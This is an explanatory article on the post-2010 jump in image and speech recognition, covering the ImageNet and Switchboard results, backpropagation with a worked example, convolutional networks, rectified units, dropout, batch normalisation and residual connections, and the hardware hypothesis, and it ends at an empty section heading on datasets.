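# Why machine perception improved so fast after 2010: neural networks, data, computing power and the hardware hypothesis

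## What changed in machine perception, and the proposed explanations

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence that turns raw sensory signals, such as the pixels of a photograph or the sound of a telephone call, into a description that a person or another program can use. Its two standard test tasks are image classification, in which a program names the main object in a photograph, and speech transcription, in which it writes out the words in a recording. Computers did both poorly for decades. Between about 2010 and 2015, error rates fell by roughly two thirds on the best-known speech test and by seven eighths on the best-known image test. Most of the gain came from neural networks, a family of methods that had excited researchers in the 1980s but that many of them had since abandoned.

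### Networks, training and scores

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For an image, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible answer, such as a red fox or a teapot.

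Training sets the network's parameters, also called weights. A training program gives the network an example with a label (the correct answer, usually supplied by a person), compares the network's output with the label, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this millions of times. Running the trained network on a new picture is called inference and takes far less arithmetic. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training or inference, counted in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers). Training compute grows with the size of the network, the number of examples and the number of passes through them.

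Most of the evidence on images comes from a yearly contest that began in 2010 and was based on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. Every team got the same 1.2 million or so training images in 1,000 categories. Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects, so a program that answered "apple" for a picture of an apple beside a strawberry could be marked wrong because the label was "strawberry". The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains. The top-5 error is the share of test images whose label is not among the five guesses.

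### The approach that led until 2012

For the best programs of 2010 and 2011, researchers decided in advance which measurements of an image mattered. They passed these hand-designed features, rather than raw pixels, to a simpler learning method, the support vector machine (SVM). The first two contest winners both worked this way, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

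The program first calculates how steeply the brightness changes at every pixel, and in which direction. Steep changes mark edges. It then covers the picture with small overlapping patches and describes each one, often using SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. SIFT divides a patch of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels into 16 cells, and in each cell tallies the edges by direction in eight bins, with strong edges counting for more. Sixteen cells times eight directions gives 128 numbers. SIFT is useful because these numbers stay much the same if the light changes or the fox moves by a pixel or two. A similar method, HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), makes the same kind of tally over a regular grid covering a whole object, and researchers used it mainly to locate things such as pedestrians.

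The program now has several thousand lists of 128 numbers describing the picture of the fox, and it condenses them into one list of fixed length. Its designers have already made a dictionary of typical patches by grouping patches from many pictures. The program records how the fox's patches differ, on average, from each entry in the dictionary. One such summary, the Fisher vector, can contain many thousands of numbers.

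The SVM then takes this summary as its input. For each of the 1,000 categories, it has one weight for every number in the summary. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score, and the program guesses the five highest-scoring categories. Training an SVM means choosing the weights so that the boundary between one category, such as foxes, and everything else leaves the widest possible margin to the nearest examples on either side.

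Only the last step in this chain learns from labels. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had championed neural networks for decades. In the slides for his course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, he, Srivastava and colleagues call SVMs "a clever reincarnation of Perceptrons", the simple networks of the 1950s. Both have a big layer of fixed features with a single layer of adjustable weights on top. If the edge tallies discard the information that distinguishes a red fox from a similar species, more labelled foxes will not recover it.

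The program that won in 2012 was a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small set of learned filters at every position in an image. It took in pixel colours and learned every later stage of processing from labelled images. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton described the program, later called AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two GPUs, chips that were built for video games and do many simple calculations in parallel.

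### The size of the jump

The organisers list the winners up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which adds that the winning error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, when the classification contest ended. Except for 2015, the main figures below are for teams that used only the contest's training images.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
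| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features, SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and partner | Hand-designed features, SVM | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (Toronto) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% (15.3% with extra images) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% (11.2% with extra images) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | Convolutional networks | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional networks | 3.57% |

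Reports of the 2012 contest usually compare the winner's error rate of 15.3% with the 26.2% of the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used Fisher vectors and simple linear classifiers. That comparison slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%, and a single one gave 18.2%. The five-network average still beat the runner-up by about ten points, far larger than the test's 99.9% confidence intervals of about half a point either side.

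The organisers also changed some of the categories between 2010 and 2012, so the early rows of the table are not perfectly comparable. To allow a direct comparison, Krizhevsky and his co-authors also ran their network on the 2010 images. Its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best feature-based method published since then. The switch to a network therefore cut the error rate by almost nine percentage points, after two years of further work on hand-designed features had cut it by two and a half.

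The winning error rate fell by more percentage points in 2012 than in any other year, but the proportional falls in 2014 and 2015 were larger. The rate fell by 36% in 2012, then by 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three years. Any explanation has to account for these later improvements as well as the 2012 result.

Speech recognition had advanced a year earlier. The standard test is Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers on an assigned topic. Programs are scored by word error rate, which is the number of words they get wrong, leave out or wrongly insert, divided by the number of words spoken. The older systems resembled the vision pipeline. Engineers cut the recording into short frames and reduced each to a few dozen hand-designed measurements of its sound. A statistical model called a Gaussian mixture scored how well the frames fitted each of several thousand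 fragments of speech sounds, and a hidden Markov model, which represents how sounds follow one another, combined the fragments into words.

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network (one with many layers) and kept the rest of the speech recognition system. The error rate on one set of calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by four research groups, reports a drop from 23.6% to 16.1% on the more widely quoted Switchboard test set.

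Both systems in that comparison learned from the same 309 hours of speech. The older method reached an error rate of 17.1% on the same test set when it had 2,000 hours of speech, made several passes over each recording and adjusted to each speaker. The network's error rate was only one percentage point lower than that, so its main advantage in 2011 was that it needed less than a sixth of the data.

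The larger falls in error came later. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) puts the Switchboard error rate at about 8% by 2015. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), from Microsoft, reported 5.8%, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), from IBM, reported 5.5%. The Microsoft and IBM systems combined several networks, and IBM's was trained on nearly 2,000 hours of speech, so the drop from 23.6% reflects many changes.

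### How the human baselines came about

Comparisons with people are based on less evidence than the machine scores. The human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. That annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about a minute each, using a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 sample pictures for each. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet's error rate on the first annotator's 1,500 images was 6.8%.

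The person and the program also made different kinds of errors. About 37% of the first annotator's errors involved fine distinctions (the contest has more than 120 breeds of dog), and another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet was good at telling dog breeds apart. About a fifth of its errors were on small or thin objects, which caused none of the person's errors. It also did poorly on filtered photos, sketches and toys.

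*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below the human annotator's 5.1%. That difference is too small to be meaningful, since a sample of 1,500 images has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The paper also warns that the result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. By the end of 2015, the error rate had fallen to 3.57%, a real lead over this one annotator, though on a test that rewards knowledge of dog breeds.

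Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. Xiong and his colleagues traced the number to a "personal communication" and could find no data behind it. They measured the rate themselves by adding the test recordings, without telling the transcribers, to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a commercial transcription firm. The professionals got 5.9% of words wrong, just above the machine's 5.8%. Saon and colleagues then hired three transcribers, had a fourth check their work, and found that the best of them reached 5.1%, so IBM's own system, at 5.5%, fell short of parity. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test appear in the training data, which helps a machine considerably. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the same transcriber got 6.8% of words wrong and the IBM system 10.3%.

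By 2015 or 2017, machines had thus reached human level on these particular tests, to within about a point, but that is little evidence of human-level perception in general.

### What had been wrong before

The usual explanation of the jump comes from the researchers who produced it. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 course, Hinton explained why neural networks had disappointed in the 1980s and 1990s. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter affects the error, was sound, but computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also started their deep networks from badly chosen weights, so the correction signal faded as it passed back through the layers.

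The evidence for a fourth item, the wrong kind of unit, comes from an experiment in the 2012 ImageNet paper. Older units passed their total through an S-shaped curve, which goes flat for large inputs, so training had almost no slope to follow. The rectified linear unit, which replaced them, outputs zero if the total is negative and the total itself if it is positive. On a small image dataset, a four-layer network of the new units reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the older units. This improvement in method shortened training much as a faster computer would have, which shows how hard it will be to separate the items on the list.

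The list also doesn't show how much each factor mattered. In a prologue added in 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In the epilogue to the same article, they called the labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Fei-Fei Li, who led the building of ImageNet, has described 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together. Nobody in this group disputes that all three mattered, but it remains an open question which one determined when the breakthrough happened.

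### The hardware hypothesis

One proposed explanation is the hardware hypothesis, the view that the pace of AI progress depends mainly on affordable computing power, and that abilities arrive as that power nears the computation that brains use. The name is a convenient label, not a standard technical term, for ideas that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others put forward. Forecasters usually meet the hypothesis as the question of when an affordable computer will match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky reviewed attempts to answer this and concluded that the point might already have passed by 2016, but he noted many reasons why it was a poor guide to what AI could do overall.

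The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

The constraint claim is that lack of computation, more than lack of ideas, held machine perception back before about 2010. Testimony from people who tried neural networks on the best machines of the time supports this. One of the builders of the Thinking Machines parallel computer, which was designed with neural networks in mind, told Web of Stories that people did run networks on it but that it was still "thousands of times too slow" to make them work. That matches Hinton's figure, although both are judgements made in hindsight. Training a network to 2012 accuracy on a typical 1990s computer with today's methods would count against the claim, because it would mean that ideas had been the bottleneck.

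The threshold claim is that machines approach human skill at a task when affordable computation approaches that of the nervous tissue that does the task. It would gain support if programs reached human error rates on images within a few years of cheap hardware reaching Moravec's estimate for the relevant tissue. Human-level scores from machines with far less computing power than the tissue would count against it. Networks may already have done this. In 2012 Krizhevsky and his co-authors remarked that their networks had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match the part of the human visual system that recognises objects, and three years later networks had overtaken the human annotator. The remark was an aside about scale, not a measurement, so how strongly it counts against the claim depends on how reliable the brain estimates are.

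The last claim, the discovery claim, is that once the hardware is cheap, researchers find within years the methods that use it well, because experiments become affordable. A burst of useful refinements soon after cheap GPUs became programmable would fit this claim. It would be strong evidence against the claim if adequate hardware had been on the market for ten or fifteen years before anyone worked out what to do with it. The claim matters a good deal for the hypothesis as a whole, because without it fast computers alone would not produce the jump, and its date would depend on when somebody happened to have the right idea.

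## The neural network methods of the 1980s and what was later added to them

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, used a training procedure that became well known in 1986 and a layout that dates back to 1980. Some of its other parts were only a year or two old. Their contribution partly determines how much of the improvement in machine perception came from hardware and data.

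### Backpropagation

To train a network, a program must work out whether to raise or lower each parameter, and by how much. Backpropagation calculates this for all the parameters with one run forwards through the layers and one run backwards, and the backward run takes about as much computation as the forward one. If the program instead nudged each parameter separately and ran the network again to see whether the error fell, a network with 60 million parameters would need 60 million runs for a single adjustment.

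The smallest network that shows the method has one input x, one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) and one output unit. The hidden unit's weight is v and the output unit's is w. The fixed curve in both is the S-shaped sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The hidden unit's output h and the final output y are

h = σ(v · x)  and  y = σ(w · h).

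If t is the correct answer, a common measure of the error is E = ½(t − y)². Training requires the slope of E for each weight, which is how fast E changes as that weight changes. This slope comes from the chain rule of calculus, by which, if one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall slope is the product of the slopes of the steps. The sigmoid's slope is easy to calculate because it equals o(1 − o), where o is the sigmoid's output.

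A change in w affects the output unit's total, then y, then E. Multiplying the three slopes gives

∂E/∂w = (y − t) · y(1 − y) · h.

A change in v affects the hidden unit's total and then h, and from there it follows the same route to E:

∂E/∂v = (y − t) · y(1 − y) · w · h(1 − h) · x.

Both formulas begin with (y − t) · y(1 − y), the error signal of the output unit, so the program calculates it only once. It multiplies this signal by w and by the hidden unit's slope to get the hidden unit's error signal. In a larger network, a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, so the program multiplies each of those units' error signals by the weight of the connection to it and adds up the results before multiplying by the slope. If there are more layers, it repeats this step for each.

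Suppose that x = 1, v = 0.5, w = 1 and the correct answer is 1. Running the network forwards gives h = σ(0.5) = 0.622 and y = σ(0.622) = 0.651, which is too low. The output unit's error signal is −0.3492 × 0.2273 = −0.0794. The slope for w is −0.0794 × 0.622 = −0.0494, and the slope for v is −0.0794 × 1 × 0.235 × 1 = −0.0187. Both are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a learning rate (a multiplier that sets the step size) of 0.5, w rises from 1 to 1.025 and v from 0.5 to 0.509. The same input now gives 0.655, slightly closer to 1.

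Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, tried the method on small puzzles. The classic one was exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. No network without a hidden layer can solve it. One run took 558 sweeps through the four possible input patterns. A harder puzzle, deciding whether the number of 1s among four inputs was odd, took 2,825 sweeps through 16 patterns, or about 45,000 presentations.

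Sceptics expected training to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve even though a better setting exists elsewhere. This happened twice in hundreds of runs on the exclusive-or problem.

### Who invented it, and why it took so long

Several people arrived at backpropagation independently. Control engineers understood the method by the early 1960s, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that Seppo Linnainmaa described it in general form in his 1970 master's thesis in Finland, without mentioning neural networks.

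Paul Werbos did have neural networks in mind when he developed backpropagation. The essay *Backstory of Backpropagation*, which draws on published interviews, says that he worked the method out as a Harvard student around 1971. His committee first doubted that it would work and later judged it too simple for a doctorate. He also asked Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, for support. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron either fires or doesn't, while backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly with their input. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. Schmidhuber credits a 1981 publication by Werbos with the first efficient application of backpropagation to neural networks.

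David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 without knowing of Werbos. Hinton told him that it would get stuck in local minima and spent more than a year on a rival method before programming backpropagation himself over a weekend. Their paper with Ronald Williams, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, appeared in *Nature* in 1986 and made the method famous. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton confirmed that many others had discovered the method earlier. In his view, the 1986 paper's contribution was to show that hidden units come to represent useful features of the input without anyone designing them.

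This history gives some support to the hardware hypothesis. Even in 1991, Minsky dismissed backpropagation because it typically took 100,000 repetitions. He thought the computers of 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive for it. With cheap computers, anyone could have tested the objection about local minima in an afternoon. But slow machines were only part of the problem. A faster computer would not have helped Bernard Widrow, who built networks in the early 1960s. He tried hard to train two layers at once and failed because his units switched abruptly from one state to the other, which left no slope to follow.

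### Convolution and shared weights

Backpropagation works for any arrangement of units whose connections don't form a loop. For images, the obvious arrangement connects every unit in the first hidden layer to every pixel. That gives the network far too many parameters for a modest set of examples, and it has to learn the same pen stroke separately at every position.

In a convolutional layer, each unit is connected only to a small window of the image, such as 5 by 5 pixels. A group of units shares one set of weights, and each unit applies them at a different position. The group's outputs form a new image, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the pattern those weights detect. Other groups with different weights produce more feature maps, which the next convolutional layer takes as its input.

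Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that blurred the exact position of each feature. Fukushima took this layout from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys, where some cells respond to an edge at one exact place and others respond to the same edge anywhere nearby. The network learned without labels, by a rule that reinforced whichever units responded most strongly.

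Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept the layout and trained it with backpropagation. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, described a network that read digits from zip codes on American mail. Its first layer had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, or 2,304 units in all, and each unit had 25 weights and a bias (a constant added to the total). The same layer can have very different numbers of parameters:

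| How the first layer is connected | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every unit to the whole 28 by 28 input | 1,808,640 |
| Every unit to its own window, with its own weights | 59,904 |
| Every unit to its own window, with one set of weights per map | 104 |

The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters, few enough to learn reliably from 9,840 training digits. The small windows reduce both the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic. Sharing weights makes up for a shortage of data but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the computer still has to do a multiplication for each connection.

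The network got 3.4% of the test digits wrong. All of its errors were on handwritten digits rather than printed ones, so its error rate on handwriting was about 4.6%. To get that down to 1%, it had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits as too uncertain. About half of the wrong answers occurred because an earlier program had split the zip codes into digits badly, and another quarter because of mistaken labels.

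Training this tiny network took three days on a Sun workstation. But once trained, it ran on a single signal-processing chip and could classify more than 30 digits per second, so the hardware of 1989 was already adequate for using such a network on small images.

LeCun's best-known digit reader, LeNet-5, followed in 1998. It had seven layers and about 60,000 parameters, and it learned from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. Its error rate was just under 1%.

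### Why deep networks trained badly

Researchers expected networks with many layers to give the best results, because each layer could combine the features found by the layer before it. But extra layers often made training worse.

The worked example above shows one reason. The correction for the earlier weight, v, was less than half as large as the one for w, because the error signal had to pass through the hidden unit's slope of 0.235. The slope o(1 − o) can never exceed 0.25, the value it has when the unit's output is 0.5. Every layer of sigmoid units that the signal crosses on its way back therefore multiplies it by 0.25 at most, before the weights are counted. After ten layers, the largest possible factor is

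0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095,

or about one millionth. If the units have outputs near 0.9, each slope is 0.09 and the factor falls to about 35 trillionths. The first layers of such a network hardly move from their random starting weights, and the later layers have to work with whatever those random weights happen to produce.

Weights can make up for the loss, since a weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25. But big weights tend to push the units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. If the weights more than offset the slopes, the signal grows from layer to layer and training becomes unstable. A signal that doubles at each of ten layers ends up 1,024 times as large. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in a 1991 student thesis in Munich.

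Rumelhart and colleagues had noticed in 1985 that the slope is greatest for units in the middle of their range. They believed this made learning more stable, because weights would change most for units that had not yet settled into being on or off. The shrinkage does little damage in networks with one or two hidden layers, which were the networks people had the computing power to train.

The limit of 0.25 applies only to the sigmoid. LeCun's networks used a similar curve, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at its centre. The signal still shrinks as units move away from the centre, but more slowly than with the sigmoid.

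### Unsupervised pretraining

According to *Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024), research on deep networks stagnated until 2006, when work by Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived enthusiasm. They trained their network one layer at a time, using the labels only at the top layer, and then adjusted all the layers together by a method other than backpropagation. The network misclassified 1.25% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine.

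*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes a simpler method of the same kind. The first layer learns features from which a program can reconstruct the input image. The second layer does the same for the outputs of the first, and so on. Finally, researchers add an output layer for the labels and adjust the whole network with backpropagation.

Pretraining gave backpropagation sensible starting weights, so the early layers were useful even if their error signals were weak. It also let the network learn from unlabelled images, which were plentiful when labels were scarce.

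Within a few years, other researchers matched the results of pretraining without using it. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain network with five hidden layers and about 12 million weights on MNIST, as the summary page *mnist-deep-mlp* describes. They used neither convolution nor pretraining. A GPU ran through the training set about 800 times, and a program stretched and tilted the digits differently on each pass. The network made 35 errors on 10,000 test digits (0.35%). Its units used the old S-shaped curve, so with enough computation a network this deep could be trained despite the shrinking signal.

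AlexNet's designers also did not use pretraining, although they expected it to help. With 1.2 million labelled images, they could manage without its ability to reduce the need for labels. Pretraining had also made deep networks easier to train, but better units and starting weights soon did this instead. It remained in use in fields where labels are scarce and raw data is abundant, above all in language, where models first learn to predict missing words.

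### Rectified units and better starting weights

The rectified linear unit replaces the S-shaped curve with f(a) = max(0, a). Its slope is exactly 1 whenever the total is positive, so only the weights change the size of an error signal as it passes back through ten active units. The sixfold gain in training speed on small images was measured against tanh units and would probably have been larger against the sigmoid. AlexNet's designers wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

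Fukushima's neocognitron had already used rectified units. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe the success of these units in deep networks as an unexpected and pleasant surprise. Their advantage, faster learning, was easy to miss on small datasets. In 2009, a group that included LeCun tested a related unit on Caltech-101, a set of a few thousand photographs. With so few examples, the main difficulty is to stop the network from memorising them, so faster learning matters little.

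A rectified unit has a slope of zero when its total is negative, so a unit that starts there may never learn. Krizhevsky and his co-authors therefore set many of the biases to 1 at the start, so the units would begin with positive totals.

The starting weights raise a similar problem of scale. Suppose that a unit adds up n inputs, and that the random weights have a variance (average squared size) of V. The variance of the total is then roughly n · V times that of the inputs. If n · V is below 1, signals fade from layer to layer, and if it is above 1, they grow. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed setting V to about 1/n. Rectified units discard about half of the signal, so in 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* recommended

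V = 2/n.

The factor of 2 matters because its effect compounds across layers. Without it, signals in a rectified network shrink by a factor of √2 at each layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. In the paper's experiments, a 22-layer network learned with either rule, though it started learning faster with the new one. A 30-layer network learned with the new rule but made no progress with the older one.

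### From LeNet-5 to AlexNet

By 2012, most of these pieces were available. The best way to see what changed is to put AlexNet beside LeNet-5.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 digits | 1,000 categories |
| Input | 32 × 32 grey pixels (1,024 numbers) | 224 × 224 colour pixels (150,528 numbers) |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Layers | 7, counting 2 averaging layers | 8, not counting 3 pooling layers |
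| Parameters | about 60,000 | about 60 million |
| Units | tanh | rectified |
| Reducing the feature maps | average of neighbouring values | largest of neighbouring values |

LeNet-5 has five layers and AlexNet has eight, not counting the layers that only reduce the size of the maps. The usual figures, seven and eight, understate the difference in depth because they include those layers for LeNet-5 but not for AlexNet.

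Both networks have convolutional layers with shared weights, steps in between that shrink the feature maps, and fully connected layers at the end, all trained by backpropagation. AlexNet also used momentum, as Rumelhart and colleagues had in their 1985 experiments. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous weight change to the current one. That fraction was usually about 0.9 in the 1985 experiments and was 0.9 in AlexNet. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call AlexNet "basically just" a network of the kind that LeCun's group had been developing for years.

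Weight sharing mattered even more at this scale. AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 units, each connected to a window of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Sharing cuts the layer's parameters from about 106 million, more than the whole network has, to about 35,000. The five convolutional layers hold about 4% of AlexNet's parameters, but removing any of the middle ones raised the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, by about two percentage points.

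Krizhevsky and his co-authors measured the effects of several smaller additions separately. Scaling down each unit's output when other units at the same position were strongly active cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points. Letting the pooling windows overlap cut it by 0.3, and averaging the predictions for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each test image cut it by 1.3. If these effects are additive, they total 2.8 points, about a third of the network's lead over the best hand-designed features on the 2010 images. The scaling step soon fell out of use, after Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found in 2014 that it did not improve their deeper networks.

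Dropout was a more important addition. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in its fully connected layers, and 1.2 million images were not enough to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. Dropout switches off a random half of a layer's units each time the network sees an example:

h′ = m · h, where m is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

During training, no unit can depend on a particular other unit being on, so each has to learn something useful on its own. Training with this method takes about twice as many steps. In testing, all units stay on, and the program halves their outputs to compensate for having about twice as many on as in training.

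Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues measured dropout's effect on the 2010 ImageNet images when they introduced the method in 2012. An early version of the network had a top-1 error of 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best published result with hand-designed features was 45.7%, so without dropout this large network, trained on a GPU, did worse than the older approach. Dropout reduced overfitting, but more labelled images would have done so too, so dropout partly made up for a lack of data.

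### Batch normalisation and residual connections

After 2012, researchers tried to add more layers and ran into the old difficulty again. Careful starting weights keep the signals at the right size only at the start, and training then changes the weights. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, corrects the size of the signals at every step. Training programs handle images in batches, for example 128 at a time in AlexNet's case. For each unit, the program takes the average μ and the variance s² of its total a over the batch, and replaces a with

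a′ = γ · (a − μ)/√(s² + ε) + β.

The fraction has an average of 0 and a variance of about 1, whatever the earlier layers output. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and training can adjust the extra parameters γ and β to give a different scale if that works better. Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of an existing Google network in one fourteenth of the training steps. They thought the method worked because it kept the inputs to each layer stable, but later experiments cast doubt on that explanation.

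Even with batch normalisation, very deep networks did worse than shallower ones. In late 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft compared two ordinary networks on ImageNet. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.9% and the 34-layer network 28.5%. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting did not explain the result. The researchers argued that shrinking gradients did not explain it either, since batch normalisation kept the signals at a healthy size. The 34-layer network could in principle have copied the smaller one and used its extra layers to pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

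He and his colleagues changed the layers so that doing nothing became easy. A residual connection adds the input of a small group of layers to its output:

y = x + F(x).

If the layers inside F don't improve the result, their weights can go to zero and x passes through unchanged. The slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), so part of the error signal also passes straight back without being shrunk by a chain of small factors. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed. The ResNet entry that won the 2015 contest combined networks of up to 152 layers.

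### Speech recognition

Neural networks entered speech recognition earlier than most accounts of the 2012 jump suggest. From about 1990, several groups built hybrids in which a network took over the job of the Gaussian mixture and a hidden Markov model still assembled the sounds into words. The network looks at a short stretch of sound and gives the probability of each speech sound. The Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound recording given each speech sound. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

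P(recording | speech sound) ∝ P(speech sound | recording) / P(speech sound).

The division corrects for the fact that some speech sounds are much more common than others.

Tony Robinson ran such networks on transputers, chips designed to work in parallel, and Nelson Morgan's group used signal-processing chips. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call this work heroic and say it made networks competitive with the best systems of the time. Competitive results did little to justify special hardware, and most groups stayed with Gaussian mixtures.

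In 2009 two graduate students in Toronto used Nvidia GPUs to train deep, pretrained networks on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences with hand-marked speech sounds. The networks slightly beat the best previous result, and several leading speech groups took up the method again. By 2010 essentially the same kind of network gave the best results on large-vocabulary tasks, and in 2012 Google put one into voice search on Android phones. The 2011 Switchboard result came from this line of work.

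The hybrid design had hardly changed in twenty years, so speech is a better case than vision for the claim that computing power was the constraint. But the networks of the early 1990s usually had one hidden layer and distinguished a few dozen speech sounds, while the later ones had several hidden layers and distinguished thousands of variants of those sounds, depending on which sounds came before and after. Both changes needed far more computation. The 2009 networks also relied on pretraining, so faster chips were not the only advance.

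### Old methods scaled up, or new ones?

MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) argues that deep learning is essentially the backpropagation of 1986, and that computers took 26 years to become powerful enough for it. Cireşan's result on MNIST is good evidence for this view, since a plain network with old-fashioned units set a record when trained on a GPU. AlexNet's designers similarly predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

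Judging by the measurements on ImageNet, the additions mattered a good deal to the 2012 result, but more computing power and data could probably have replaced them. Rectified units saved training time, which a faster computer also does, and dropout made up for a shortage of images. Someone with a computer several times faster and a larger ImageNet might have won with the methods of 1998, though nobody seems to have run that experiment at the time.

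This is harder to say of the later gains. From 2012 to 2015, the winning error rate fell by more than three quarters, although the contest's training set did not grow. Networks became deeper and used more computation, but He's comparison shows that extra layers alone could make the results worse. Networks needed residual connections for the additional computation to reduce error.

All of these additions are short formulas that a 1980s computer could have evaluated. Researchers overlooked them or found them late because most of their benefits appear only in networks that were too big to train before GPUs. This fits the discovery claim, that cheap hardware leads researchers to the methods that use it well. Rectified units are an especially good example, because Fukushima used them in 1980, when nobody had a network large enough to show how much they helped.

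Michael Nielsen predicted in *Recent progress in image recognition*, a chapter on LibreTexts, that historians would remember the breakthrough of 2011 to 2015 even if nobody still used convolutional networks, dropout or rectified units. Convolution soon had a serious rival in the vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats them like the words of a sentence. Each layer compares every patch with all the others and mixes into it information from those that match best, however far away they are. The network therefore has to learn from data that nearby pixels belong together, an assumption built into convolutional networks.

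The first vision transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but better after pretraining on about 300 million labelled images. Transformers have since become the usual choice for large systems that handle both images and text, while convolutional networks remain common where data or computing power is limited. Transformers replaced convolutional networks more because of convenience and scale than because of a clear advantage in accuracy. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that convolutional networks did about as well with the same amount of training compute.

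Vision transformers still learn by backpropagation, and they apply the same weights to every patch, much as a convolutional layer does at every position. They also depend on residual connections and a close relative of batch normalisation. Residual connections and batch normalisation were both introduced in 2015 for convolutional networks, but the ideas remained useful in models that replaced convolutional layers.

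## What larger datasets contributed

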